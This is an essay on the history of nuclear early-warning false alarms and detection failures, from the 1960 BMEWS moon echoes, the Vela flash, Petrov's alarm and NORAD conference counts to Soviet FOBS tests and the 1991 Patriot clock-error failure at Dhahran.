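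The first station, near Thule in northwest Greenland, began limited operations on 1 October 1960. Its four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, swept two thin fans of radar energy across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer would use these crossings to estimate the missile's path and predict where it would land. Thule did not yet have a tracking radar, which could have followed a single suspicious object. The Air Force wanted one partly to reduce false alarms.

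On 5 October the moon rose through the fans. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radar's pulses traveled 240,000 miles to the moon and returned 2.6 seconds later, looking exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. A pulse radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, took only three hundredths of a second. The radar had therefore sent many newer pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, and the computer matched the echo to one of those.

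McManus, a former Thule technician, writes in *BMEWS* (1996) that the designers had apparently not considered that their beams could reach the moon and return to receivers sensitive enough to detect the echo. The account is probably secondhand, since McManus worked on the tracking radar, which Thule did not yet have in October 1960.

The alarm level at NORAD rose to five, the highest, but the staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. The timing was also wrong for a missile. The upper fan's report came about 20 minutes after the lower fan's, whereas a missile 1,200 miles away would have climbed from one fan to the other in roughly a minute. This clue came too late to help in the first minutes.

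Accounts differ on how serious the alarm was. Time describes "a frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways, and credits Brainerd Holmes, who managed the project for the contractor RCA, with identifying the moon by telephone from his home. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) puts the system's certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent, a figure absent from Ray's history. McManus says NORAD shut the doors of its Cheyenne Mountain bunker for hours, which cannot be right because NORAD then worked in a building at Ent Air Force Base. Ray's calmer version draws on command records, although the Air Force had an interest in making the episode sound routine. McManus and Ray agree that the echoes failed the computer's tests for a real missile.

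RCA engineers then built a filter, which McManus calls the "Moon Gater." It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so the receiver had tuned away by the time an echo returned from the moon. Operators switched it on only when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. While it was on, the receivers ran slightly out of tune and warning lights in the control room turned yellow. This narrow rejection rule relied on a delay that no missile within range could produce, so it carried little risk of rejecting echoes from a real attack.

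The next false alarms came from electrical interference caused by vehicles near the antennas and test equipment in the receiver rooms. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments were harder to deal with because they crossed both fans as a missile would. In July 1961 engineers modified the systems at Thule and at the second station, in Clear, Alaska, to keep satellite data from raising alarms. Ray does not explain how the modification worked. Any such filter could also have hidden an orbital weapon, but no country had one in 1961.

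### The flash over the South Atlantic

Shortly before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, an American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded two pulses of light that looked like a nuclear explosion. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to detect secret nuclear tests. No country announced a test, and the flash could have come from anywhere in an area 3,000 miles across, which included the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the tip of Africa and part of Antarctica.

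A nuclear fireball in the air brightens twice. The first flash lasts about a thousandth of a second. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it glows and turns opaque, and the fireball dims because this air hides its much hotter interior. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again and the interior shines through in a second, longer flash. Larger bombs take longer to reach each stage, so analysts can estimate a bomb's power from the timing. The September signal fitted a small explosion of a few kilotons at most.

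The White House asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina, an MIT electrical engineer, to review the evidence. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. It gave three main reasons.

1. The satellite's two light sensors disagreed. They had different sensitivities, but a distant explosion should have affected both in a fixed proportion, as earlier tests had. In September the proportion changed during the second flash. An object close to the satellite could cause this by crossing the two sensors' fields of view differently.
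2. The Vela satellites had recorded other flashes that nobody could explain. Analysts called them "zoo" events, and some had features of a nuclear signal.
3. The panel found no persuasive evidence of an explosion from other instruments.

The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off particles, which reflected sunlight into the sensors as they drifted past.

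Calling the flash a zoo event did not explain it, because the label only meant that the cause was unknown. The category did show that the sensors sometimes produced puzzling signals without a bomb. But how strongly this counts against a bomb depends on how closely the other zoo events resembled this flash. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, argues that no known natural event can imitate the double flash, and that analysts later confirmed every other double flash as a nuclear test.

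That perfect record is strong evidence that imitations are rare. However, the earlier double flashes came mostly from French and Chinese tests, which those countries did not try to hide. Before September 1979, the satellites had recorded neither a convincing imitation nor a secret atmospheric test. Either one would have been a first, so the record alone was not enough to choose between the two explanations.

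Many officials and government scientists disagreed with the panel, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A separate, CIA-sponsored panel of scientists had already judged a test likely. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) reports that a senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by politics. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb near southern Africa. Such a finding would have embarrassed his administration, which had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority. That is a reason to read the panel's report carefully, but it does not refute the argument about the sensors.

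Other instruments and samples have since become central to the dispute.

| Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a wave in the upper atmosphere that morning, moving from southeast to northwest. | Observers there had not seen one like it, but natural disturbances also produce atmospheric waves. |
| The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it linked to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south of Africa. | This would be independent of the satellite, but the laboratory's full report remains secret. |
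| Sheep in southeastern Australia had traces of iodine-131 in their thyroids soon afterward. | Half of any iodine-131 decays in eight days, so it came from recent nuclear fission. The amounts were small, and tying them to the flash depends on reconstructing the winds and rain. |
| American aircraft collected air samples and found no fresh nuclear debris. | This counts against a test, though a small explosion over a remote ocean might leave little to find. |

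doc.surf's *Vela incident*, an encyclopedia article, notes that sheep in New Zealand showed no such trace. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer also attacked the argument about the sensors. They reported that a similar mismatch appeared in Vela 6911's records of confirmed explosions, although it began later in those signals. They also objected that the panel had offered no worked-out model of how a meteoroid could produce the flash.

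The evidence now favors a nuclear test, most likely an Israeli one, but does not prove it. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and the US government has not publicly replaced the panel's conclusion. If there was a test, the panel rejected a true detection because one detail failed to match, on a satellite that was ten years old. Lack of time would not explain that error, because the panel's distinguished scientists studied the case for months. Their caution was still defensible in 1980, when the sheep data were not part of the public case and a false accusation would have done diplomatic harm.

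### Sunlight passes the Soviet checks

Soviet engineers tried to avoid false alarms by choosing orbits that gave their satellites a different viewing angle. American satellites looked down at the Earth, where sunlight on clouds and other bright sources could resemble a launch. Soviet warning satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the Earth's edge. A missile climbing above the horizon would appear against black space, with fewer bright things behind it.

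The design had a weakness at certain times of year. Soon after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, three days after the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and an American missile field lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite's sensor. The computer reported a missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension at the time, including Soviet worries about a NATO exercise planned for that autumn. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

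Petrov later told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that the computer gave this one its highest reliability rating. These checks gave less protection than their number suggests, because they all used data from the same satellite. A patch of sunlight that resembled a rocket plume well enough to pass one check was likely to pass others, so the system needed a second view of the missile field.

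Specialists watching the satellite's images told Petrov that they could not see a missile, though his instructions gave priority to the computer. He also knew that the military had rushed the system into service the year before, and he did not trust it. He telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles.

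Ground radars eventually showed nothing unusual, which confirmed Petrov's decision after he had made it. Some accounts list the radar evidence among his reasons, but the radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have picked up real ones only several minutes later.

Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight on the cloud tops. According to press accounts summarized in a paper posted by the National Security Archive, Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. Encyc, an online encyclopedia, reports that the Soviet Union later compared the data with data from a geostationary satellite. That satellite stayed above one point on the equator and viewed the missile fields from another angle, so the same reflection was unlikely to cause a false detection by both satellites.

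Popular accounts often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it unlikely that he did so single-handedly, since a launch would have required decisions by others. Either way, the incident supports requiring dual phenomenology even for a signal that matches the expected pattern perfectly. It offers less support for rejecting unfamiliar signals, because the computer misidentified the sunlight as a familiar missile.

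### How often NORAD met to discuss harmless events

In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler compare the 1983 alarm to a threat assessment conference, the second of three stages in which American commanders evaluated a possible attack. They place Russia's 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket at the third stage.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described these stages in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after investigating two false alerts in June 1980. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

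The Air Force released NORAD's annual counts in 1984.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

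The 999 conferences on possible threats are the best measure of alarming detections, and none was caused by an attack. The routine conferences are a poorer measure because NORAD also called them when it moved or reconfigured a sensor. Both counts leave out anything that software or a station crew had already discarded, so the true number of harmless detections was higher. There were no threat assessment conferences after 1980, perhaps partly because under a stricter procedure NORAD was likely to stop if the sensor site did not confirm the warning.

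After 999 harmless cases in a row, the next one could still be an attack. If each case had carried a 0.3 percent chance of being an attack, a run this long would still occur about one time in 20. Officers had other reasons to think the chance was much lower. The counts are a strong reason to check an alarm before acting on it, but a weaker reason to delete it unexamined.

Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four threat assessment conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980:

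- On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and impact.
- On 9 November 1979 someone accidentally fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, which then showed a mass attack.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the area that one of them appeared to threaten was unusual.
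- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put false numbers of missiles into NORAD's messages to other command posts.

Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, learned of the first of these by telephone at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his account of wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes." The object had belonged to a harmless class, satellites, but it behaved like a missile because it was falling to Earth.

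NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero attacking missiles, and in the June incident the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, saw two submarine-launched missiles on its display, then more 18 seconds later. Its crews started their aircraft engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the reports did not follow the sequence the officers expected from a missile attack.

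The first two reasons came from comparing independent channels, and they would have been just as useful against an unfamiliar weapon. The third depended on the assumption that a real attack would look as the officers expected. Satellite warning depended on a similar one. Hart and Goldwater explain that operators compared each heat source with those previously observed from Soviet missiles. A new missile would have no earlier observation to match.

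Officers' readiness to reject a report also depended on the political situation. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two could justify high confidence in an attack. If intelligence already suggested war during a crisis, a false alarm from one sensor might be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD also considered treating an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

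Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. They were less sure that the same people could handle a real attack if stray or erroneous data came first. Controllers relied on checklists to act quickly under pressure, and the senators asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario.

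## Soviet orbital bombardment tests, 1965 to 1967: a new weapon recognized from its trials

American analysts identified one new kind of nuclear weapon before the Soviet Union put it into service. From December 1965, they watched Soviet tests of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), which attacks from low orbit. They had almost two years to study more than a dozen flights before the US government announced the weapon in November 1967.

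### A missile that flies like a satellite

*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (McNamara, 1967) contains the first official public figures on the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls along a predictable arc. A FOBS levels off at about 100 miles and coasts until it is some 500 miles and three minutes from the target, when a rocket engine slows it and the warhead drops out of orbit. Nobody can calculate where it will land until that burn. The flight can also be up to ten minutes shorter than an ordinary missile's.

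To gain these advantages, the Soviet Union had to accept a smaller and less accurate warhead on the same booster. McNamara put the warhead at one to three megatons and thought it too inaccurate to destroy missiles in their silos. It could still destroy bombers if it arrived before they took off.

The low path also kept the weapon below the horizon of the northern BMEWS radars for longer. A radar at ground level has a line of sight to an object 800 miles up from about 2,600 miles away, but to one 100 miles up from only about 900. Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, estimated in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (1967) that this left about four minutes of warning. A FOBS could also take the longer route over the Southern Hemisphere and approach the United States from a side that BMEWS did not face. The northern radars would not detect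 it at any point in that flight, which would last about an hour.

### A description before the first test

In March 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that "global rockets" could arrive from directions "where warning facilities cannot be installed," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005). FAS, a scientists' organization that studies weapons, calls this the first hint of the FOBS concept.

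In July 1963, American intelligence agencies gave analysts a more precise description of what to look for. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) describes a "fractional orbit" weapon that the Soviet Union would launch at the start of a war, on a nearly global path, to avoid American warning systems. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could develop one between 1965 and 1970. They also reasoned that the Soviets could have little confidence in an untested orbital weapon, and that the tests should be observable at least a year or two before the weapon was accurate and reliable.

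Much of the estimate was wrong. The agencies expected warheads of 25 to 100 megatons or more, and because of the cost they doubted that the Soviet Union would deploy any militarily significant orbital weapon that decade. But they had described the flight path and its purpose more than two years before the first test.

People who expect a weapon can also see one that doesn't exist. According to Gyűrösi (2010), in *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program*, the Soviet Union paraded a missile called the GR-1 through Red Square as a working weapon, although it had ended the missile's development without a single test launch. Western analysts believed it was in service and gave it a NATO name. The real FOBS was a different design, based on the large SS-9 missile, and analysts identified it from its flights.

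### From odd flights to a named weapon

The first flights did not look like tests of an orbital weapon. Hughes reported that three early shots followed a suborbital path to the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Soviet Far East. The National Security Archive describes how American antennas recorded the signals that Soviet missiles and spacecraft sent to the ground. Analysts could therefore compare each new flight with older ones.

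On 17 September 1966 the Soviet Union began sending the payloads into orbit. The first two attempts ended in explosions, and the first probable success came in January 1967. The rockets took off due east from Tyuratam in Central Asia. The payloads were meant to circle nearly the whole Earth in under 88 minutes and come down at Kapustin Yar, about 800 miles west of the launch site. This was puzzling because most satellites stay up for days or longer, and an ordinary missile test does not require circling the Earth.

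NORAD (1967) was already calling the series a fractional-orbit bombardment system, without the qualifier "probably," in its weekly intelligence review of 26 May. Its analysts counted Cosmos 160, launched nine days earlier, as the eighth test and the fifth in orbit. They thought only one of the five orbital tests, Cosmos 139, had succeeded. Near the end of Cosmos 160's first circuit, radar showed a payload, a tank and four fragments. One circuit later, it showed 16 fragments but no payload or tank. The analysts tentatively concluded that the payload had failed to come down on schedule and that Soviet controllers might have blown it up.

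They also noticed that the orbital tests came about 56 days apart and predicted the next for mid- or late July. It came on 17 July. Two more followed by 8 August, so the interval was useful for only one forecast.

Hughes told the secretary of state on 14 August that the latest flight was the eleventh test of "what probably is" a FOBS. The last three tests, all within about three weeks, had apparently succeeded. Hughes took this to mean that the Soviets had solved their main problems and were checking the system before deployment.

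Others in the government still disagreed. A New York Times report of 17 October 1967 described considerable disagreement until recently, though most analysts now suspected practice for bringing down a nuclear warhead from orbit. The same day, a staff member named Berg sent a memo to the head of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the president. Berg compared four explanations:

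- a fractional or full orbital bombardment system
- a low-flying missile that would take the usual northern route and evade BMEWS
- tests of warheads or decoys that needed the instruments at Kapustin Yar
- practice for bringing spacecraft back from the moon

Berg thought the launches were most likely connected to a moon mission. A spacecraft returning from the moon to Soviet territory would have to enter the atmosphere through a very narrow window, and the Soviets had recently raised with Britain and Madagascar the possibility of an emergency in the Indian Ocean. Berg also saw no gap in the Soviet arsenal that a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) would fill, and pointed out that the eastward launches could not reach the United States. A launch to the north or south would get less help from the Earth's rotation, so it would need a more powerful rocket.

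The memo contained good evidence against its own conclusion. Signals intercepted near the end of the flights suggested that the payloads carried instruments identical or similar to those used in Soviet warhead tests. Landing from the moon was difficult, so the Soviets might want practice, but that would have been true whether or not these flights were practice. Berg's second explanation also supplied the missing military purpose, since a FOBS could evade BMEWS too.

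In his announcement on 3 November, McNamara said it was still "impossible to be certain" what the tests represented. He said they could conceivably belong to a re-entry program for space vehicles, but told a reporter that a FOBS was more likely. He also said the evidence had become strong enough only in the past month or two. But NORAD had named the weapon in May, and Hughes had called it probable in August. McNamara probably meant the point when the government agreed. As late as 18 October, a White House aide expected that the intelligence agencies might meet to discuss the question. Time magazine suggested other reasons for the announcement's timing, including congressional hearings on missile defense and the chance that Moscow would unveil the weapon at the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

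The published test counts seem to conflict, partly because some exclude the suborbital launches. Astronautix, an online encyclopedia of spaceflight, lists one more early launch than the American documents do.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Astronautix | 4 | Launches from December 1965 to May 1966 |
| NORAD, May 1967 | 8 | 3 suborbital and 5 orbital tests |
| Hughes, August 1967 | 11 | 3 suborbital and 8 orbital tests |
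| New York Times, October 1967 | 9 | Shots since September 1966 |
| Time, November 1967 | 11 | Launches since September 1966 |

NORAD's and Hughes's counts agree once the three summer flights are added. The two press counts leave out the suborbital shots and apparently a March 1967 launch that failed to reach orbit. That leaves seven of Hughes's eight orbital tests, and two flights in September and two in October bring the total to Time's eleven. The extra launch in Astronautix's count may have failed on the pad, or the United States may not have detected it.

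### Which sensors could give warning

Officials also gave conflicting accounts of the defenses. Hughes wrote in August that a mass attack might be detectable at launch, but that the Defense Department's program included no system to do this. The first experimental satellite would not be ready until mid-1970. Less than three months after Hughes wrote, McNamara told reporters that over-the-horizon radars were already coming into use.

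Timing explains part of the difference. McNamara said the radars had become operational only in the previous 60 days and would not be fully ready until February 1968. But they had been in development for years, and he recalled mentioning them publicly in 1964. Hughes may have meant only satellites, or the intelligence bureau may not have known how far the secret radar project had advanced.

An over-the-horizon radar bounces radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. In the forward-scatter version used here, transmitters and receivers stood on opposite sides of the Soviet Union. A rising rocket disturbed the ionosphere, which changed the received signal. Because the radar detected the launch itself, a weapon could not avoid detection by taking a southern route.

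Two White House aides, Spurgeon Keeny and Robert Ginsburgh, disagreed about how well the radar worked. The LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025) contains their memos from that November. Keeny reported that the radar had detected 105 of 109 launches. It had detected 18 of 20 daytime launches and 13 of 18 nighttime launches of the SS-7, which he considered similar to a FOBS for this purpose. Defense officials expected the expanded system to give 90 percent confidence against a single launch. Ginsburgh replied that "high" confidence in strategic matters usually meant more than 97 percent, and that the night result was only about 70 percent.

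Ginsburgh's objection was strong for a single missile but weaker for a large attack. At the night rate, the chance of missing all five rockets in a five-missile launch would be about 0.2 percent if each detection were independent. The detections might not be independent, because poor conditions in the ionosphere could hide several rockets at once.

Estimates of the warning time differed too. McNamara said roughly 15 minutes, while *Time* reported 30. An attack over the south would give more warning than one over the north, which may explain some of the difference. Ginsburgh put the useful warning at 11 to 16 minutes, and the bombers on alert needed 15 minutes.

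Detecting a launch also did not show whether the rocket carried a weapon or a satellite. When a reporter asked how anyone would distinguish a FOBS from a satellite, McNamara answered that a single weapon would be of no value to the Soviets. They would need a very substantial number to destroy roughly 40 bomber bases, and a mass launch would reveal the attack. This answer was reasonable for an attack on bomber bases, but a single launch would still be ambiguous.

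The DSP infrared satellites, introduced from 1970, could detect a FOBS launch on either route. According to Gyűrösi, later radars in California and Massachusetts widened ground-based coverage. The Soviet Union activated its first FOBS unit in August 1969, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 18 months after the over-the-horizon radars were due to be ready. It eventually had 18 FOBS silos and took the last missile off duty in 1983.

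The defenses were ready in time because the Americans had begun work on the radar before the first test. If they had waited until Hughes or McNamara was confident about the weapon, they would have had two years or less to build the radar.

### If the first flight had been an attack

In December 1965, no early warning radar faced the southern route. Gyűrösi thinks that if the Soviet Union had used the weapon then, without testing it, the first sign of the attack would have been the electromagnetic pulses from the nuclear explosions.

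On the northern route, BMEWS would have had a few minutes to observe objects moving at orbital speed. Its computer could not have predicted where they would land, because they would not yet have fired their braking engines. NORAD's staff could therefore have dismissed a real FOBS until the last three minutes of its flight, as they had dismissed the moon's echoes in 1960. This is an inference, since the public documents do not explain how the BMEWS software treated orbiting objects in 1965.

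Such an attack would have had poor odds. By NORAD's count, only one of the first five orbital tests succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would need 11 missiles for a 90 percent chance that at least one worked, or 440 to have that chance at each of 40 bomber bases. Even 440 might not be enough if the missiles shared a design fault. An attacker would need far fewer to destroy a few command centers in Washington, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American planners feared this kind of attack.

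To make the weapon reliable, the Soviets had to repeat their trials where American sensors could observe them. Using records of earlier flights, analysts could group unlabelled examples into a new class and match it to the weapon described in 1963. But they never saw a complete attack. The payloads flew at an inclination of about 49 degrees, not over the poles, so analysts had to infer the southern route from what they knew of the weapon's purpose. The Soviet Union also announced the payloads as scientific satellites, much as China described its 2021 test of an orbital glider as a routine spacecraft trial.

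Analysts also had time to make mistakes. Berg's memo did no apparent harm, because nobody had to act on it that day and two more test flights followed before the end of October. An officer who saw the same kind of payload approaching over the Arctic would have had about four minutes to choose among Berg's explanations.

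## The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991

American analysts had almost two years to work out what the Soviet orbital tests were, but a missile-defense crew may have only a minute. A computer therefore selects which radar echoes to treat as a missile and ignores the rest. On the night of 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud, most likely because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud hit a warehouse that the US Army was using as a barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

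The Patriot combines a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. Engineers designed it to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and the Army later adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles such as the Scud.

### Predict, open a gate, accept or reject

A radar's computer has to decide which echoes belong to the same track, and there can be many echoes to sort. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of a US Army history of the war, explains that Iraq's lengthened Scuds often broke into three pieces on the way down, so five missiles could look like fifteen.

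To limit the number of echoes it considers, the computer uses the target's last known position and velocity to predict where the next echo will appear, and rejects any echo outside a region around that point, called the gate. The gate is larger when the prediction is less certain.

The standard test, as given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), accepts a detection if

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ γ

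Here z is the new detection, written as a column of numbers such as range and bearing, and ẑ is the column of their predicted values. The ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number, d². The matrix S describes how far detections normally fall from the prediction in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, expresses the difference relative to that normal error. The threshold γ sets the size of the gate.

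Suppose the normal error is 50 meters in range and 200 meters sideways, and the two errors are unrelated. A detection 100 meters beyond the predicted position and 200 meters to the side has d² = (100/50)² + (200/200)² = 5. One that is 200 meters beyond it with no sideways error has d² = (200/50)² = 16. The second is slightly closer to the prediction in meters but much harder to explain as ordinary error. With γ at 9.21, the computer accepts the first and rejects the second.

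Engineers choose γ by deciding what share of true echoes they are willing to lose. With two measurements and normally distributed errors, the gate keeps a share of 1 − e^(−γ/2) of the true echoes, so a γ of 5.99 keeps 95 percent and a γ of 9.21 keeps 99 percent. The gate's area is proportional to γ, as the formula in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) shows, so raising γ from 5.99 to 9.21 makes the gate about 50 percent larger and admits more stray echoes. In dense traffic, gating can cut the candidates for a track from dozens to a handful.

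The 99 percent figure holds only if ẑ and S are right. If the prediction is wrong by more than the gate's width, the gate excludes most true echoes, and the detections it accepts reveal little about the error. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) calculates how gating biases the statistics of accepted detections when the tracker's model is perfect. With two measurements and a 95 percent gate, the average d² of accepted detections is about 1.685, compared with 2 for all true detections, because the gate removes the largest errors. An engineer who checked only the accepted detections would overestimate the tracker's accuracy.

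### A third of a second

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the Patriot's version of the test in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The radar first searched its whole beam. When an echo had the characteristics of a Scud, the computer calculated where the object should appear next and processed only the echoes from that area. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. GAO gives no formula, and the Patriot's test may have been simpler than the textbook one, but it depended on the prediction in the same way.

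To predict a position, the computer needed to know how much time had passed. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the digits off, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths:

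3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

GAO put the error at 0.3433 seconds and the gate's displacement at 687 meters, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second. But GAO's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 meters per second, which would displace the gate by only 575 meters. The higher speed fits the Army history, which reports that Scuds reached six times the speed of sound. Either displacement was far too large, since GAO's table shows the target already outside the gate at 137 meters, after about 20 hours.

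The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the computer has been running. If the software shortens the times of both pulses in the same way, the errors almost cancel when it subtracts one time from the other. Over one second, the remaining error would displace a Scud's predicted position by about two millimeters.

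Skeel inquired further and learned that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software could therefore subtract a truncated time from a more accurate one. The table shows the effect on two pulses one second apart after 100 hours of operation.

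| Conversion used | First pulse (s) | Second pulse (s) | Calculated interval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 359,999.657 | 360,000.657 | 1.000 |
| New for both | 360,000.000 | 360,001.000 | 1.000 |
| Old, then new | 359,999.657 | 360,001.000 | 1.343 |

The computer then looked for the Scud where it would be a third of a second later. Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention the second conversion. His account is still the better one because it explains why such a tiny error mattered. By his account, the failure happened because the conversion had been improved in only some places, since the errors would have canceled if the old conversion had been used everywhere.

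### A warning without a number

The fault had shown up two weeks earlier in Israel, where crews attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift grew steadily with time, the system would reach that point after about 20 hours of running, but GAO found that the Army had not used the data to calculate this limit.

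The Israelis could measure the shift because their targets were off center but still inside the gate. At 100 hours the same rate gives a shift of 250 percent. A battery with that shift would have tracked no Scuds, so it would have had no data for measuring the error.

The project office had corrected software ready by 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming. It did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. That assumption fit the original design, since a Patriot in Europe would have moved every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and cities. Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its last restart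 was around the day of the warning or earlier. Another restart would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

Reports conflict on whether a warning went out. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on internal Army documents, says that technicians sent no alert bulletins to the field because they considered the change minor, as "no prior related tracking problems had been seen." GAO investigated later and describes the message of 21 February in detail, so its account is probably right. Both agree that the Army didn't instruct crews to restart their computers regularly.

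The new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on congressional and press sources, adds that the software tapes did not have the highest delivery priority.

People at Dhahran knew about the missile before it landed. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the base, and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At a Scud's speed, that left less than 20 seconds. Saǧlam reports that a unit farther forward had tracked the missile and that Alpha's crew was expecting it. The crew had this independent evidence of a real target, but their own screens showed nothing, so they had no track to fire at. Satellite warning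 typically gave batteries a minute or two to prepare. Even if someone had thought of restarting the system, that would have used up most of the time.

A working gate might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot interceptors could hit Scuds.

### Was the Scud too fast?

An early press account suggested that the cause was closer to a failure to recognize something new. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a message to an online discussion group, summarizes a June 1991 article in *Aviation Week*. The article's source, a retired officer from the Patriot project, said that the Scud had flown faster than normal and exceeded limits in the targeting software, so the system did not display it. If so, the software rejected objects above a certain speed, much as air-defense radars filter out slow ones.

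GAO's report does not support this. Its investigators examined the tracking programs and the machine instructions behind the error, and they do not mention a speed limit. The clock error of 0.34 seconds was also large enough to lose an ordinary Scud. In that time, anything faster than about 400 meters per second moves more than the 137 meters GAO gives for the edge of the gate, and the Scud flew at least four times that fast.

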